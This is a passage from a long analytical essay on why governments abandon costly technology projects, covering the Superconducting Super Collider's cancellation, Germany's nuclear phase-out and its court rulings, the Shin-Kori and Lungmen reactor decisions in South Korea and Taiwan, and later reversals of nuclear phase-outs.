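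Texas had also lost influence. Jim Wright, the House Speaker from Fort Worth, resigned in 1989. George H. W. Bush, who claimed Texas as his home state, lost the presidency in 1992, and Senator Lloyd Bentsen left Congress in January 1993 to become Clinton's Treasury secretary. That left Texas with two Republican senators, who were attacking Clinton's economic plan while asking him to help save the collider. His administration supported it only weakly. But Bush was still president when the House first voted against the project, and the Senate, where losing Bentsen should have hurt most, kept supporting it. These departures may explain why nobody rescued the collider in October 1993, but they do not explain why it was in trouble.

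The end of the Cold War removed one reason to spend billions showing that American science led the world, though the Space Station, also a prestige project, survived. The Cold War's end also put defense engineers out of work, which should have helped the collider in districts that wanted to replace military contracts.

The division among physicists was probably more damaging. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids, complained of the "almost complete irrelevance" of particle physics to real life and to other sciences. He and others feared that the collider would take money from their own fields. David Goldston, then an aide to Boehlert, said that such warnings influenced Congress. The warnings let members oppose the collider without seeming to oppose science. Boehlert called the collider good science that the country could not afford.

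The collider also lacked foreign partners. The department had counted on about $1.7 billion from other countries, but by the end of 1992 it had received about $15 million, mostly in labor and materials. The problem began with the government's case for the machine as a national project. The day after Reagan approved it, his energy secretary called it "an American project" and said in the same press conference that he wanted other countries to share the cost. The Europeans had CERN to pay for, and Canada's expected contribution of $25 million was more than the country spent on particle physics in a year.

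The collider's prospects depended largely on Japan. Japan wanted solid support in Congress before it contributed, and many members of Congress wanted foreign money before they gave that support. In early 1993 Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's energy secretary, circulated a draft letter from the president asking Japan for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected strongly because Japan might conclude that Washington cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter. Riordan, who found the memos in Clinton's presidential library, thinks the money might have saved the project. It would have covered only about a ninth of the remaining cost, but it would have answered House opponents, who objected in every debate to the lack of foreign money. A signed agreement would also have given the State Department a reason to defend the collider.

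### The Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider

In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 against the collider, and in the same week it kept the Space Station by a single vote. The members, the deficit and the public mood were the same for both votes. The Station was more expensive, and NASA had just redesigned it under pressure to cut its cost. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) shows how far support for both projects had fallen. A year earlier the House had voted 237 to 181 against ending the Station.

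The most obvious difference was that the Station supported many more jobs, in many more places. A spokesman for the collider said his project "was big enough to be visible" but not big enough for its jobs to outweigh the case against it. His account agrees with Cohen and Noll, and Cohen had already named the Station as a program whose appeal lay in its contracts. The Station also had foreign partners, who had joined under American leadership, so ending it would have meant breaking promises to other governments.

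A one-vote margin is too narrow to show which of these mattered more, or to rule out that one member's mood decided the result. Factors that applied equally to both programs, such as the deficit, the new members and the end of the Cold War, can explain why both were in danger, but not why the House kept one and rejected the other by 130 votes.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider is a closer technical match. Its estimated cost grew from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. It had a serious overrun in 2001, and dozens of its magnets failed soon after it started in 2008. No government publicly tried to cancel it. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb give much of the credit to the way CERN makes decisions. Its member states belong by treaty and govern the laboratory through a Council that represents their science ministries and usually acts by consensus. The project did not need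 a new vote in each parliament every year, and no parliament could call its director to testify under oath, as Congress did with Roy Schwitters, the American collider's director.

The Council also dealt with the same kinds of disputes that American physicists carried on in newspapers and congressional hearings. Ministries worried about other sciences could object before the project started, and CERN had to adjust the plan to satisfy them. CERN also had to find partners first, and by the time the Council gave final approval in 1996, more than 20 countries, including Japan and the United States, had committed money or equipment.

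Besides the treaty, CERN had the advantage of an existing tunnel, smaller accelerators and a staff used to working together. The Americans built a new laboratory on open land, at an added cost that Riordan and his coauthors put at about $2 billion. The European overrun, at a little over half the 1996 estimate, was also much smaller than the American one, and a doubling of the cost might have strained the Council's patience too. Still, CERN's members had committed themselves together before their collider's worst years, while the House could stop the American collider with a single vote during its own.

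Cancelling the collider did not bring more money to the other fields of physics whose members had complained about it. American particle physicists successfully lobbied for a larger role at CERN instead, where physicists used the Large Hadron Collider to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

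## Germany's nuclear phase-out, 1998 to 2023

Germany closed reactors that had been selling electricity for decades, whereas the Super Collider was unfinished when Congress cancelled it. In 2010 Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about 22 percent of its power, and several ranked among the best performers in the world. The last three shut down on April 15, 2023. Because the plants were already built, neither the cost of finishing them nor rising construction estimates can explain the decision.

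### A quantity of electricity for each reactor

The Social Democrats resolved at their 1986 party conference, after Chernobyl, that Germany should give up nuclear power within ten years. They got the chance to act in 1998, when they formed a government with the Greens, a party with roots in the antinuclear movement. The coalition negotiated with the utilities instead of ordering closures. The two sides reached an agreement in 2000, and parliament made it law in 2002.

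The agreement set how much more electricity each reactor could produce before it had to close. Negotiators started from an operating life of 32 years, which, according to a 2016 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court, they considered long enough for owners to recover their investment and make an adequate profit. They then converted the remaining years into an amount of electricity, using output in the 1990s as a guide and setting the yearly figures generously. In a simplified example, a reactor that had started in 1985 and produced 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year had 17 years left in 2000, so its owner could sell another 170 billion kilowatt-hours.

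Because the limit was on how much electricity a reactor could generate and not on when it had to close, one that stood idle for a year of repairs kept its allowance and could close a year later. Owners could also move allowances from old plants to newer ones.

This arrangement gave the German utilities time to recover their investment by selling power, whereas New York had persuaded LILCO to give up Shoreham by letting it bill customers for a plant that never opened. In return, the German utilities gave up licenses that had no time limit, and the government promised not to disturb their plants while they remained open.

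RWE's Mülheim-Kärlich reactor stopped in 1988, soon after it opened, because of a licensing dispute. RWE later dropped a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its license application in exchange for an allowance to generate a set amount of electricity at its other reactors. In August 2011 it still had 99 billion kilowatt-hours of this allowance left, nearly ten years of output from a typical plant.

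Only two of Germany's 19 reactors closed in the agreement's first ten years. Three others were expected to close in 2008 or 2009 but were still open in 2010, with electricity left to produce under the agreement. Owners who hoped for a friendlier government had some reason to go slowly. However, the court later found no sign that Vattenfall had deliberately delayed the phase-out, although its Krümmel reactor had stood idle for long periods.

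### Two reversals in eight months

A government friendlier to nuclear power took office in 2009, when Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats. In December 2010 it extended the operating lives of the seven oldest reactors by about eight years and those of the other ten by about 14, an average of 12. The government called nuclear power a "bridging technology" that would supply electricity until renewable sources could take over.

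On March 11, 2011, a tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt at Fukushima in Japan. Within days Merkel's government ordered a three-month shutdown of Germany's oldest reactors. Eight plants stopped and never restarted. World Nuclear News, which takes the industry's side, objected in *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) that Merkel had acted without independent advice on whether the plants were safe. On July 31 a new law cancelled the extension and, for the first time, set a final date for every reactor.

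The table uses dates from Kirchhof's volume. For the eight plants that stopped in March 2011, the last column gives that year.

| Reactor | First power | Closing year expected in 2001 | After the 2010 extension | Under the 2011 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | 1975 | 2008 | 2016 | 2011 |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | 1976 | 2009 | 2017 | 2011 |
| Biblis B | 1977 | 2011 | 2018 | 2011 |
| Brunsbüttel | 1977 | 2009 | 2018 | 2011 |
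| Isar 1 | 1979 | 2011 | 2019 | 2011 |
| Unterweser | 1979 | 2012 | 2020 | 2011 |
| Philippsburg 1 | 1980 | 2012 | 2026 | 2011 |
| Krümmel | 1984 | 2016 | 2030 | 2011 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | 1982 | 2014 | 2028 | 2015 |
| Gundremmingen B | 1984 | 2016 | 2030 | 2017 |
| Philippsburg 2 | 1985 | 2018 | 2032 | 2019 |
| Gundremmingen C | 1985 | 2016 | 2030 | 2021 |
| Grohnde | 1985 | 2017 | 2031 | 2021 |
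| Brokdorf | 1986 | 2019 | 2033 | 2021 |
| Isar 2 | 1988 | 2020 | 2034 | 2022 |
| Emsland | 1988 | 2021 | 2035 | 2022 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | 1989 | 2022 | 2036 | 2022 |

The 2011 law was an abrupt and drastic change from the 2010 extension, but it mostly returned Germany to the schedule that the utilities had accepted in 2000. Seven of the eight reactors that stopped in 2011 had been due to close by 2012 anyway, and most of them had already run for 32 years. Only the eighth, Krümmel, lost several years. The other nine reactors received closing dates no earlier than those estimated in 2001. The comparison is rough because the 2001 dates were estimates, and owners could have moved unused allowances to newer plants and run those longer.

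### What the owners could claim

Three of the four big utilities, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, challenged the 2011 law in the Constitutional Court. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, and state-owned companies normally cannot claim constitutional rights in Germany. The court made an exception because a company owned by a foreign government had no other way to defend itself against an act of parliament.

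In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 phase-out law. It held that the closures were not an expropriation, because the state had ended the use of the plants without acquiring anything for itself. It also held that parliament could withdraw the 2010 extension of the plants' operating lives without compensation, because the owners had done nothing to earn the extension and had held it too briefly to adapt to it.

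The utilities argued that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. The judges accepted this but still ruled for the government on this point. They reasoned that whether a country tolerates a technology with a tiny chance of an enormous accident is a political decision, and that parliament may respond when public tolerance changes. But they added that a shift in public mood alone will often not justify a sudden change that destroys the value of protected investments.

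The Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its ruling, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), describes two violations of property rights. One concerned money that owners had spent on their plants between December 8, 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the government announced the moratorium. The judges said the owners could reasonably feel encouraged to invest and did not have to expect the same parliament to reverse its decision so soon.

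The larger violation concerned the allowances from 2002, some of which RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use. These allowances had the force of a vested right, which protects an owner against later changes in the rules. They deserved special protection because they were compensation for the loss of unlimited licenses. The fixed shutdown dates prevented Vattenfall from producing about 46 billion kilowatt-hours, some 30 percent of its original allowance. RWE stood to lose 36 billion to 42 billion kilowatt-hours, or 5 to 6 percent of its original allowance.

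The government could not argue that the two companies should sell their unused allowances, because E.ON and EnBW, the fourth utility, were the only likely buyers and could largely set the price. The judges pointed out that parliament could have avoided the problem by staggering the closures differently, without moving the final date.

In its 2016 ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until June 2018 to fix the law. Parliament passed an amendment that year, but the court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains that it never took effect, so the state still owed the utilities a remedy. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the four companies about 2.4 billion euros, and they dropped their remaining lawsuits. On the day of the 2016 ruling, Clean Energy Wire (2016), a news service covering German energy policy, had carried the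 prediction that "The companies' billion-euro demands are done for". That was too confident, but the state owed a modest sum for ending an entire industry because the plants had earned back most of their cost before they closed.

The utilities won a separate case over a tax on nuclear fuel, which they had paid from 2011 through 2016. In 2017 the court declared the tax void, ruling that the state may not invent new kinds of taxes (Energy and Climate Law, *Second Win For the Nuclear Industry in Germany Shatters Legal Design*, 2017).

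### The last winter

Germany had relied on Russian gas, and as supplies fell and prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many people wanted to keep the three remaining reactors running past their planned closing date. Clean Energy Wire's *Why is Germany phasing out nuclear power* (2023) reports that polls in mid-2022 showed a majority in favor of an extension. By April 2023, about two-thirds of Germans opposed closing the reactors. The Free Democrats, who by then governed with the Social Democrats and Greens, also wanted an extension.

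Chancellor Olaf Scholz kept the reactors running for three and a half months past the end of 2022, after a government study found that they could help keep the grid stable. He did not extend their operation further because reactors could replace only a little of the missing gas, most of which Germans used for heating and industry. The operators did not want a longer extension either. They had reassigned staff and ended contracts with suppliers, lacked fuel, and would have struggled to renew the licenses. They had also invested in renewable power and wanted to be able to plan.

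By 2023 the phase-out had become hard to reverse. The utilities had gained when the government changed course in 2010, but another change would now have cost them money. They had spent a decade preparing to close their plants, which made it difficult for a majority of voters to keep them open.

### Why Germany and not Britain

The Greens' place in government is the most obvious explanation for the first decision, although the Social Democrats had adopted the same aim 12 years before they governed with the Greens. The 2011 law came from a coalition that did not include the Greens, but they influenced it by competing for its voters. In late March 2011 the Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, a state they had long governed, and it got Germany's first Green state premier. Eder and Stadelmann-Steffen (2023), in *Bringing the political system (back) into social tipping relevant to sustainability*,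 count this defeat among the reasons parliament moved so fast. The defeat cannot have caused the moratorium, which Merkel had already announced, but the approaching election may have.

Decades of protest helped make the phase-out possible, and the protests first succeeded in Baden-Württemberg. In February 1975 builders began work on a reactor at Wyhl, in a wine-growing district near the French border, without the final license. Farmers and activists from nearby Freiburg occupied the site, and a month later a court halted construction. In 1982 another court ruled that the plant was legal, and 30,000 people demonstrated in response. The state premier, a Christian Democrat, then said that the plant would not be needed before 1993, and it was never built.

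In Bavaria, the industry abandoned a partly built spent-fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in the late 1980s, after violent clashes between demonstrators and police. Kirchhof and her coauthor Helmuth Trischler say it is still unclear whether the protests, the economics or the death of the plant's main political backer ended the project. At Kalkar, near the Dutch border, the government abandoned a breeder reactor without starting it, and in 1995 sold the site for 2.5 million euros to an entrepreneur who turned it into an amusement park.

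The protests probably did most to make a phase-out possible by helping to end reactor construction. No new commercial reactor opened in Germany after 1989. By 1998 the industry consisted mainly of companies running plants they had already paid for, and few domestic builders stood to lose future orders.

The Fukushima accident explains the timing of Germany's 2011 decision better than the reasons for it. Swiss and British politicians saw the same accident but did not respond as Germany did. The Swiss government proposed not replacing the country's reactors when they wore out, but set no date for closing them. Swiss voters accepted the plan in 2017, after rejecting several earlier proposals to give up nuclear power and approving only a ten-year moratorium in 1990. Eder and Stadelmann-Steffen argue that Germany was already close to a majority for a full exit in 2011, while the two sides in Switzerland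 had been evenly balanced for years. They also stress that Swiss citizens could veto policy. The argument about the veto is convincing, but the claim that Germany was on the verge of a change is harder to test because it was made after the outcome was known.

Britain kept its reactors and planned new ones while Germany phased its reactors out. Johnstone and Stirling (2015), in *Comparing Nuclear Power Trajectories in Germany And the UK*, took nine possible explanations from earlier research and considered which country each one made more likely to abandon nuclear power. The economic and industrial explanations mostly pointed to Britain. Germany had twice Britain's nuclear capacity, got a larger share of its electricity from nuclear power, and had a much stronger industry making nuclear equipment and running plants. Britain also had the best wind resources in Europe, so replacing its reactors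 should have been easier.

The political explanations fit Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power and Britain's decision to keep it. Germany had larger anti-nuclear protests, higher scores in international rankings of democracy, and a Green party that could win power under proportional representation. Britain had nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered submarines, whose reactors Rolls-Royce builds, so its armed forces had an interest in keeping nuclear skills in the country.

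In their abstract, Johnstone and Stirling give the most weight to the military difference between Germany and Britain and to the quality of democracy. They are more cautious about the military in their summary table, where they rate the picture as mixed and closure as only marginally more likely in Germany, because Britain formally separates civilian from military nuclear work. They also acknowledge that their finding is a correlation in a single pair of countries. Sweden and Switzerland weaken both explanations, because neither has nuclear weapons and both rank high as democracies, yet both kept most of their reactors running long after their governments had promised an exit.

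The growth of the renewable energy industry better explains why the decision lasted than why politicians made it. Renewables supplied 6 percent of Germany's electricity consumption in 2000, the year the same coalition passed a law guaranteeing payments to wind and solar producers. By 2020 the share was 46 percent. The agreement with the utilities therefore came before the industry had much political influence, but after 2011 many companies, including the utilities themselves, had plans that assumed the reactors would close.

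German coal may be a more useful comparison than British nuclear power, since it involved the same parties and voters and many of the same companies. Coal did more damage to the climate and to health, but Germany did not agree to abandon it until 2020, with a deadline of 2038. Mining had shaped whole regions for 200 years and had employed a large, proud workforce with political allies. Nuclear power was newer and had few such communities behind it. Pierson's account of policy feedback would predict coal's survival, because more people depended on coal for their living.

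### What the closures cost

The best-known estimate, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), puts the cost of the closures after Fukushima at about $12 billion a year. They used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate how the rest of the electricity system had responded. Over 70 percent of the cost was the value they placed on deaths from air pollution, about 1,100 a year in the version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Those figures imply at least $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on how economists value a life.

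The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the estimate to between 3 billion and 8 billion euros a year, still more each year than the whole 2021 settlement. Deaths from pollution remained the largest part of the cost. Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and net imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear output. According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, the closures also raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at their customers' expense.

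The economists weighed these costs against the benefits of a lower accident risk and less radioactive waste, and concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to consider the closures worthwhile. The natural counterargument draws on the Constitutional Court's reasoning about rare catastrophes, since a society may reasonably pay more than the expected damage to avoid a disaster it could not recover from. That justifies some extra spending, but coal smoke kills people every year, and the public has never given those deaths as much attention as reactor accidents.

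The estimated cost of the 2011 law also depends on the baseline. Without the law, the reactors would have run under the 2010 extension, and the estimates roughly measure the loss of that extra operation. If the extension had never passed, seven of the eight plants that stopped in 2011 would probably have closed within about a year anyway. Against that baseline, the 2011 decision cost much less, and most of the cost came from the agreement of 2000.

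The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) estimated that closing the last reactors would raise carbon dioxide emissions by about 40 million tonnes in the short term, until new wind and solar plants replaced the lost power. Two supporters of nuclear power, Rainer Moormann and Anna Veronika Wendland, calculated in 2020 that keeping the last six reactors running until the end of the decade could allow the state of North Rhine-Westphalia to close all its plants burning lignite, the dirtiest coal, and so cut Germany's total emissions by 10 percent.

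Some researchers reply that the European Union caps total emissions from power plants and industry, so extra emissions in Germany force cuts elsewhere and slightly raise the price of permits. This is a reasonable argument about carbon dioxide, at least while the cap holds. The cap does not protect people downwind of German coal plants from air pollution, although people near plants that close in other countries may benefit.

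Defenders of the phase-out also credit it with the growth of renewable power. Rainer Baake, who helped draft the first exit law, says that the coalition passed the renewables law in 2000 so that closing reactors would not mean burning more coal. Renewables now produce much more electricity than the reactors did in 2000, and coal's share of generation fell from 43 percent in 2011 to about 23 percent in 2020. But Germany could have built the same wind and solar plants while keeping its reactors, and coal would then have fallen faster. No one can know whether voters and politicians would have supported the subsidies without the phase-out.

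Another defense of the phase-out is that new wind power cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour around 2021, against more than 15 for new nuclear power. This is a good argument against building reactors but a weak one for closing existing ones, because most of the 15 cents is the cost of construction, which had already been spent. Keeping the plants open required spending on fuel, staff and upkeep, which was low while they were running normally. By April 2023, however, the fuel was nearly used up and the staff had been reassigned, so keeping the last three open would have meant spending heavily again.

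## Half-built reactors in Taiwan and South Korea, and phase-outs undone

Germany's reactors had earned back most of their cost before they closed. South Korea and Taiwan had to decide whether to finish reactors that had cost large sums and never sold any electricity, and their decisions were the opposite of what the spending would predict. South Korea finished two reactors whose physical construction was only about a tenth done. Taiwan gave up two that had cost almost $10 billion, although one was ready for testing and the other was 90 percent built.

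### Shin-Kori 5 and 6

Moon Jae-in won the South Korean presidency in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power, which supplied about a third of the country's electricity. He had pledged to stop construction of Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two 1,400-megawatt reactors on the southeast coast. The state-run operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, had already spent about $1.4 billion on them. *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (Jang 2017) puts the project at 28.8 percent complete overall but only 10.4 percent in construction. The higher figure presumably includes design work and equipment orders.

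Jang also gives an estimate of $2.3 billion for the total loss if Moon cancelled and labels all of it sunk, but only the $1.4 billion already spent was. The other $900 million was probably mostly compensation that South Korea would owe contractors only if it stopped, so it was a sound reason to continue.

Critics attacked the plan to stop, citing the money spent and the jobs that people near the site expected. Moon responded by handing the decision to a panel of citizens and promising to accept the result. During the campaign he had also wanted a public deliberation about units 3 and 4. His government left them out because they were more than 90 percent built by the time he took office, according to a professor and environmental activist interviewed for *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021).

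Work on units 5 and 6 stopped in July for three months, which the operator expected to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. A committee of nine ran the deliberation, and both sides could strike names from the list of candidates for the committee. According to Participedia, an online catalog of experiments in public participation, the committee surveyed 20,000 people, and 5,981 of them volunteered to take part. It drew 500 of the volunteers at random, balanced by age, sex and opinion of the project, and 471 stayed to the end.

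The members had 33 days. They received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter by each side, and half of the copies had the chapters in reverse order. They watched 11 video lectures and could question experts from both sides. From October 13 to 15 they met in Cheonan, heard more presentations, argued in groups of nine or ten, and answered a final survey. Many complained that an hour per session was too short for ten people to talk.

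The survey found 59.5 percent for resuming construction and 40.5 percent for cancelling it. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) gives the count as 275 to 196, or 58.4 percent for resuming, so the committee presumably weighted the answers to match the population. In the same survey, 53.2 percent wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5 percent wanted no change and 9.7 percent wanted more. At least some members must therefore have voted both to finish the reactors and to rely less on nuclear power.

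Members rated safety most important, at 6.7 on a scale of 7, ahead of a stable electricity supply at 6.33 and the environment at 6.29. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that members who cared more about stable supply and generating costs tended to vote for finishing the reactors, while those who cared more about safety and the environment tended to vote against. About 130 members were undecided before the three-day meeting. Only about 13 of them were still undecided afterward, and most of the rest chose to finish.

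Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, infers that panel members wanted less nuclear power in the long run but did not think other sources could replace it soon. This would make the two votes consistent. In The Dissolve's *nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a journalist who supported the phase-out argues instead that the sunk-cost fallacy swayed the panel because the industry repeated it and most newspapers never corrected it. He also thinks that asking about the reactors and the long-term policy together invited people to compromise.

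The survey cannot settle the argument about sunk costs, because the six considerations that Kim, Lee and Ngumo analyzed did not include the money already spent. The essay's other claim, that the people whose livelihoods depended on the project did most to persuade the panel, has some support. When the survey asked members what the government should do if it cancelled the reactors, they mentioned compensation for local residents 71 times and compensation for local companies 26 times. Kim and Yim attribute the demands about residents to the last speech the members heard, in which an opponent described the damaged health of people living near reactors. That is plausible for residents, but the speech does not explain the concern for companies.

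Moon ordered work to resume in October 2017. He used the other vote to justify a plan to reduce the number of reactors from 24 to 14 by 2038. Huang, Chen and Park see the panel as a party tool that let him drop an expensive promise without taking the blame. They seem right about the effect, although Moon had agreed to accept the panel's decision before he knew what it would be, and the result disappointed the environmental groups that had supported him.

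### Lungmen

Lungmen, Taiwan's fourth nuclear plant, stands on the coast east of Taipei. It was to have two American-designed reactors of 1,300 megawatts each. The Kuomintang (KMT), which had introduced nuclear power during its decades of one-party rule, was governing again and wanted to open the plant. By April 2014 the plant had cost almost $10 billion, according to WISE International's *Taiwan halts fourth power plant*.

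The Fukushima accident in 2011 had revived opposition to nuclear power in Taiwan, which also has frequent earthquakes. About 200,000 people joined protests in March 2013 and about 80,000 a year later, but neither protest stopped work on the reactors. Students then occupied the legislature for 24 days, until April 10, 2014, over a trade agreement with China, in what became known as the Sunflower movement. The sociologist Ming-Sho Ho, writing at the time, expected the wave of protest to continue.

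On April 22 Lin Yi-hsiung, a former leader of the opposition Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), began an indefinite hunger strike against the plant. He said the authorities had ignored public opinion and left him no choice (AFP's *Taiwan anti-nuclear activist starts hunger strike* (2014)). Five days later as many as 50,000 people blocked main roads in Taipei, according to Common Dreams (2014). That day Premier Jiang Yi-huah told Lin that the government would halt construction (Focus Taiwan's *Premier delivers nuclear plant decision to hunger striker* (2014)).

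The hunger strike probably determined the timing of the government's decision more than its outcome. Much larger crowds had already turned out against the plant, and protesters had just occupied the legislature. The government could have waited for the crowds to go home, but it had to act quickly while a well-known politician was starving.

The premier did not cancel the plant outright. Builders stopped work on the second reactor at once, but engineers finished testing all 126 systems of the first by July 2014, according to *Lungmen No. 1 Nuclear Reactor Passes Safety Checks* (Li, 2014). The government then planned to seal the first reactor for three years from 2015 without loading fuel. As at Zwentendorf, this kept open the possibility of using it later.

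### Why the plant nearer completion lost

Based on the cost to complete, the case for finishing Lungmen was much stronger than the case for finishing Shin-Kori 5 and 6. More than two-thirds of the Korean project remained to be done, while Lungmen had little left to build, although its operator still had to satisfy the regulator and would later have to deal with the waste.

The two countries' nuclear industries differed more than the figures for their reactors did. South Korea had developed its own reactor design and was selling it to the United Arab Emirates, so its reactors supported domestic manufacturers and considerable national pride. Taiwan bought its reactors from abroad and had no comparable chain of suppliers, as Huang, Chen and Park point out. Its nuclear spending had therefore created fewer defenders. South Koreans repeatedly brought up jobs and contracts when they argued about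 Shin-Kori, and Moon's opponents could point to companies and towns that would suffer.

Nuclear power also played a different role in the two countries' politics. In Taiwan, the anti-nuclear movement grew alongside the campaign for democracy, and the DPP made opposition to nuclear power part of its case against the KMT. In South Korea, nuclear power was hardly an election issue before 2017. Isozaki argues that both publics wanted much the same thing, a gradual move away from nuclear power, and that domestic constraints led them to opposite choices. Later Taiwanese referendums only partly support her argument, because the results have swung from one vote to the next.

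### Three votes and a turnout rule

The DPP won the presidency in 2016, and the next year its legislative majority added a 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power to the Electricity Act. Supporters of nuclear power collected signatures for a referendum to repeal the deadline. The election commission rejected 24,000 signatures submitted late in the process, until a court ordered it to accept them. In November 2018 voters approved the repeal with 59.49 percent in favor, and the deadline lost legal force three days later.

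Voters had removed the phase-out deadline, but the government kept closing reactors as their 40-year operating licenses expired. The economics ministry confirmed that it would not extend the licenses.

In 2019 the DPP amended Taiwan's referendum law so that referendums would no longer fall on the same day as general elections. Civic groups warned that turnout would drop. Turnout matters because a proposal passes only if it wins a majority and the yes votes amount to at least a quarter of all eligible voters.

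In December 2021, in the first nuclear referendum under the new rule, voters rejected opening Lungmen by 4,262,451 votes to 3,804,755, according to Focus Taiwan's *REFERENDUMS 2021/4th Nuclear Power Plant referendum defeated* (2021). The proposal needed 4,956,367 yes votes to pass, which at 41 percent turnout meant the support of about 61 percent of those voting.

Anti-nuclear groups credited the result to worries about earthquakes near the plant (Taipei Times (2021)). Those worries were real, but voters rejected all four questions on the ballot that day, including one on pork imports, by nearly identical margins (Taipei Times, *Voters say ‘no’ to all four referendum questions*). Many were probably voting for or against the government, so the result is weak evidence of what Taiwanese people thought about finishing a plant on which they had already spent $10 billion.

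Taiwan disconnected its last working reactor, Maanshan 2, when its license expired on May 17, 2025. The reactor had supplied about 3 percent of the island's electricity. Within days the opposition-controlled legislature called a referendum on restarting the plant. On August 23 voters overwhelmingly supported a restart (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*), but the proposal failed because it needed yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters. Turnout was under 30 percent (Li, Ho and Chen, *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*), so passing would have required more than 83 percent of the ballots.

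Many Taiwanese nevertheless thought President Lai Ching-te of the DPP was softening his party's position in his remarks after the vote, bne IntelliNews reported in *Taiwan’s vote to switch on nuclear power falls short*. In November 2025, three months after the referendum fell short, the economics ministry approved a report from the state utility, Taipower, that found a restart feasible at two of the closed plants (World Nuclear Association's *Taiwan, China*). The DPP government was now studying how to reverse its own phase-out.

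### How long phase-outs have lasted

Several European phase-outs have also come apart, though at very different speeds.

| Place | Decision to stop | Reversal | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Referendum of 1980, with a deadline of 2010 | Laws of 2010 and 2023 allowing new reactors, and of 2025 financing them | Six of 12 still running |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Law of 2025 | Two with permission to run until 2035 |
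| Switzerland | Vote of 2017 against new reactors | Government proposal to lift the ban | Four running, with no closing dates |
| Italy | Referendums of 1987 and 2011 | Government plans for small reactors | None since the late 1980s |
| Taiwan | Law of 2017, with a deadline of 2025 | Deadline repealed in 2018, restart under study since 2025 | None since May 2025 |
| South Korea | Plan of 2017 to shrink the industry | Construction of two shelved reactors resumed | New reactors still opening |

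Sweden's parliament ended the country's nuclear phase-out in June 2010, when it voted 174 to 172 to let owners replace old reactors with new ones on the same sites. Two reactors had closed during the phase-out. Owners closed four more between the vote and the end of 2020, mainly because electricity was cheap and a special tax on reactors made the older ones unprofitable.

A right-wing coalition that took office in 2022 went further. In 2023 parliament removed the limit of ten reactors and the rule that new ones must stand on existing sites. In May 2025 it passed a law allowing the state to help finance new plants. The law is better understood as an offer of money to companies that might build reactors, since 15 years of legal permission had not persuaded anyone to start. In a Taipei Times opinion article, the Taiwanese professor Edwin Yang instead calls it a plan to build reactors.

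On May 15, 2025, Belgium's parliament voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to drop the country's nuclear phase-out and allow new reactors, according to *Phasing out nuclear power* (2026) by de Rougemont and Debiez, who both campaign against nuclear power. The government had already decided in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, to keep two reactors running until 2035.

The Swiss energy minister, Albert Rösti, wants to lift the ban on new reactors that voters accepted in 2017. By mid-2026 the ban looked likely to be lifted, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine that favors nuclear power. Opponents plan to collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a popular vote, so voters may reject the change. In Italy, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government wants small reactors but had not found investors as of 2025.

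South Korea's phase-out was the shortest. Moon had shelved two planned reactors, Shin-Hanul 3 and 4, after the manufacturer Doosan had spent 700 billion won (about $571 million), mostly on building them. The operator feared a lawsuit and described the decision as a deferment. The project resumed after a conservative president took office in 2022, and by spring 2024 earthmovers were preparing the site, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Anti-Nuclear Placards*. In two polls in January 2026, 69.6 percent and 61.9 percent of respondents wanted the government to go ahead with further new plants (Asia Business Daily). The 2017 panel's decision to finish the reactors lasted, but its decision against nuclear power did not.

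### What changed

Energy security and prices best explain the timing of the Belgian decision. The loss of Russian gas in 2022 and the jump in prices made European governments reluctant to close power plants that needed no gas. Cheap gas from fracking had the opposite effect in the United States in the previous decade, pushing sound reactors into early retirement without any law against them. Taiwan and South Korea import over 90 percent of their energy, so a threat to shipping or a jump in fuel prices hits them especially hard.

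Climate policy came earlier and worked more slowly. When most phase-outs began, the alternative to a reactor was often a coal plant, and few voters objected to its carbon dioxide. By the time Sweden voted in 2010, its government could defend nuclear power as a way to limit emissions. Climate policy later increased demand for electricity too, because replacing coal and oil in factories takes a lot of power. Yang writes that Swedish demand is nearly certain to double in two decades because of coal-free steel, biofuel and hydrogen.

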